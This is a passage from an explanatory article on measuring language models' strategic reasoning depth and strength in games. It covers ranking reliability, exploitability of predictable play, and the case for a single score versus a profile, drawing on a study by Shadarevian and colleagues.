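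When models are only ranked by depth, the choice of anchor doesn't matter in games where changing it shifts every player's estimated depth equally. Ranking also takes fewer games when the models differ widely. In Shadarevian and colleagues' data, rankings based on five random games had a median correlation of 0.89 with the ranking from all 50, though one in twenty had a correlation below 0.68. But a user can't predict what any model will choose from the ranking alone.

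Reporting a model's capacity separately from the level it chooses on its own is most useful for safety. Several models could follow an opponent's reasoning for eight or more steps when told the opponent's level, but models often choose low levels when they aren't told. An evaluator who saw only the low level might underestimate how deeply the same model would reason against an opponent it considered capable. The level a model chooses on its own is the better guide to its everyday behaviour.

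A rule would combine a player's capacity with the level the player expects of the opponent. In the simplest version, from Alaoui and Penta's theory, the player goes one step beyond that expected level unless their capacity is too low. To test such a rule, researchers would have to fit it to some combinations of games and opponents and check whether it predicts the others better than a constant level does.

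Shadarevian and colleagues tried something similar for strength, predicting each model's result in a game from five measures of the game's complexity. The predictions explained about a third of the variation between games for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4, and almost none for Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.1. A low figure doesn't always mean the predictions failed, because a model whose strength hardly varies between games has little variation to explain. But a game's complexity doesn't yet reliably predict how a given model will do in it.

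### Depth and exploitability

A high level of strategic reasoning doesn't protect an agent from exploitation. In the 11–20 game, an agent that always plays level 1 asks for 19, and an opponent who knows this asks for 18 and earns 38. An agent that always plays level 3 asks for 17, and the opponent asks for 16 and earns 36. The level-3 agent is almost as easy to exploit because its choice is just as predictable.

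To measure exploitability, an evaluator must know how often the agent makes each choice and calculate what the best possible opponent would gain. Shadarevian and colleagues did part of this by giving models the same prompt ten times in situations where equilibrium play is random. GPT-6 Astra gave more than one answer in only 9 percent of these situations. But if it played the equilibrium everywhere else, the best opponent would gain only about 0.02 chips per deal from this predictability, compared with about 0.13 chips against the weaker models. Predictable choices therefore lose much more in some games than in others.

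A model can be strong overall and able to find a game's equilibrium, yet still do badly against an imperfect opponent. GPT-6 Astra leads the overall ranking but did worse than the average model in one simple three-card game. It had correctly worked out that the equilibrium includes some bluffs, but its opponent, Llama 3.3 70B, called every time, so GPT-6 Astra lost six chips on each bluff.

### The case for keeping one number

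The best argument for a single number is that many users care about a model's average over many situations. A company might use the same agent in thousands of different negotiations, and the model-by-game effects would largely cancel out across them, as they do across test games. Even if levels in any two games correlate at only 0.2, an average over 13 games predicts the average over 13 new ones fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

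One number is also easy to measure and test. Shadarevian and colleagues closely predicted how models would rank in ten new betting games. They recorded the prediction before any model played, so its success is strong evidence that the average was useful. The average didn't simply reflect general ability. The correlation between models' strength in the 50 games and in the six games of other kinds was still 0.90 after controlling for their position on LMArena, a general leaderboard for language models, though the interval was wide (0.34 to 1.00). A more detailed profile is more likely to fit the tested games by chance, so it should replace the average only if it predicts new games better.

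A depth score can be easier to interpret alongside a second measure. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) describes each model by its depth of reasoning and its decision sharpness, which is how consistently it picks the action its reasoning favours. The paper uses all 144 distinct types of two-player games with two actions each. This makes it easier to tell a shallow player from a careless one, because a player at a fixed level should choose differently from a random player in a recognisable set of games. It also makes clear which games the depth score averages over.

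The case for a single number is weaker for depth than for strength. More chips are always better in a betting game, but the best level of reasoning depends on the opponent, so a high average level doesn't necessarily mean that a model plays well. Researchers could still test a depth score as Shadarevian and colleagues tested their own score, by recording each model's predicted level in a new family of games before it plays. If the predictions were no more accurate than assigning every model the average level for that family, the score would add nothing.
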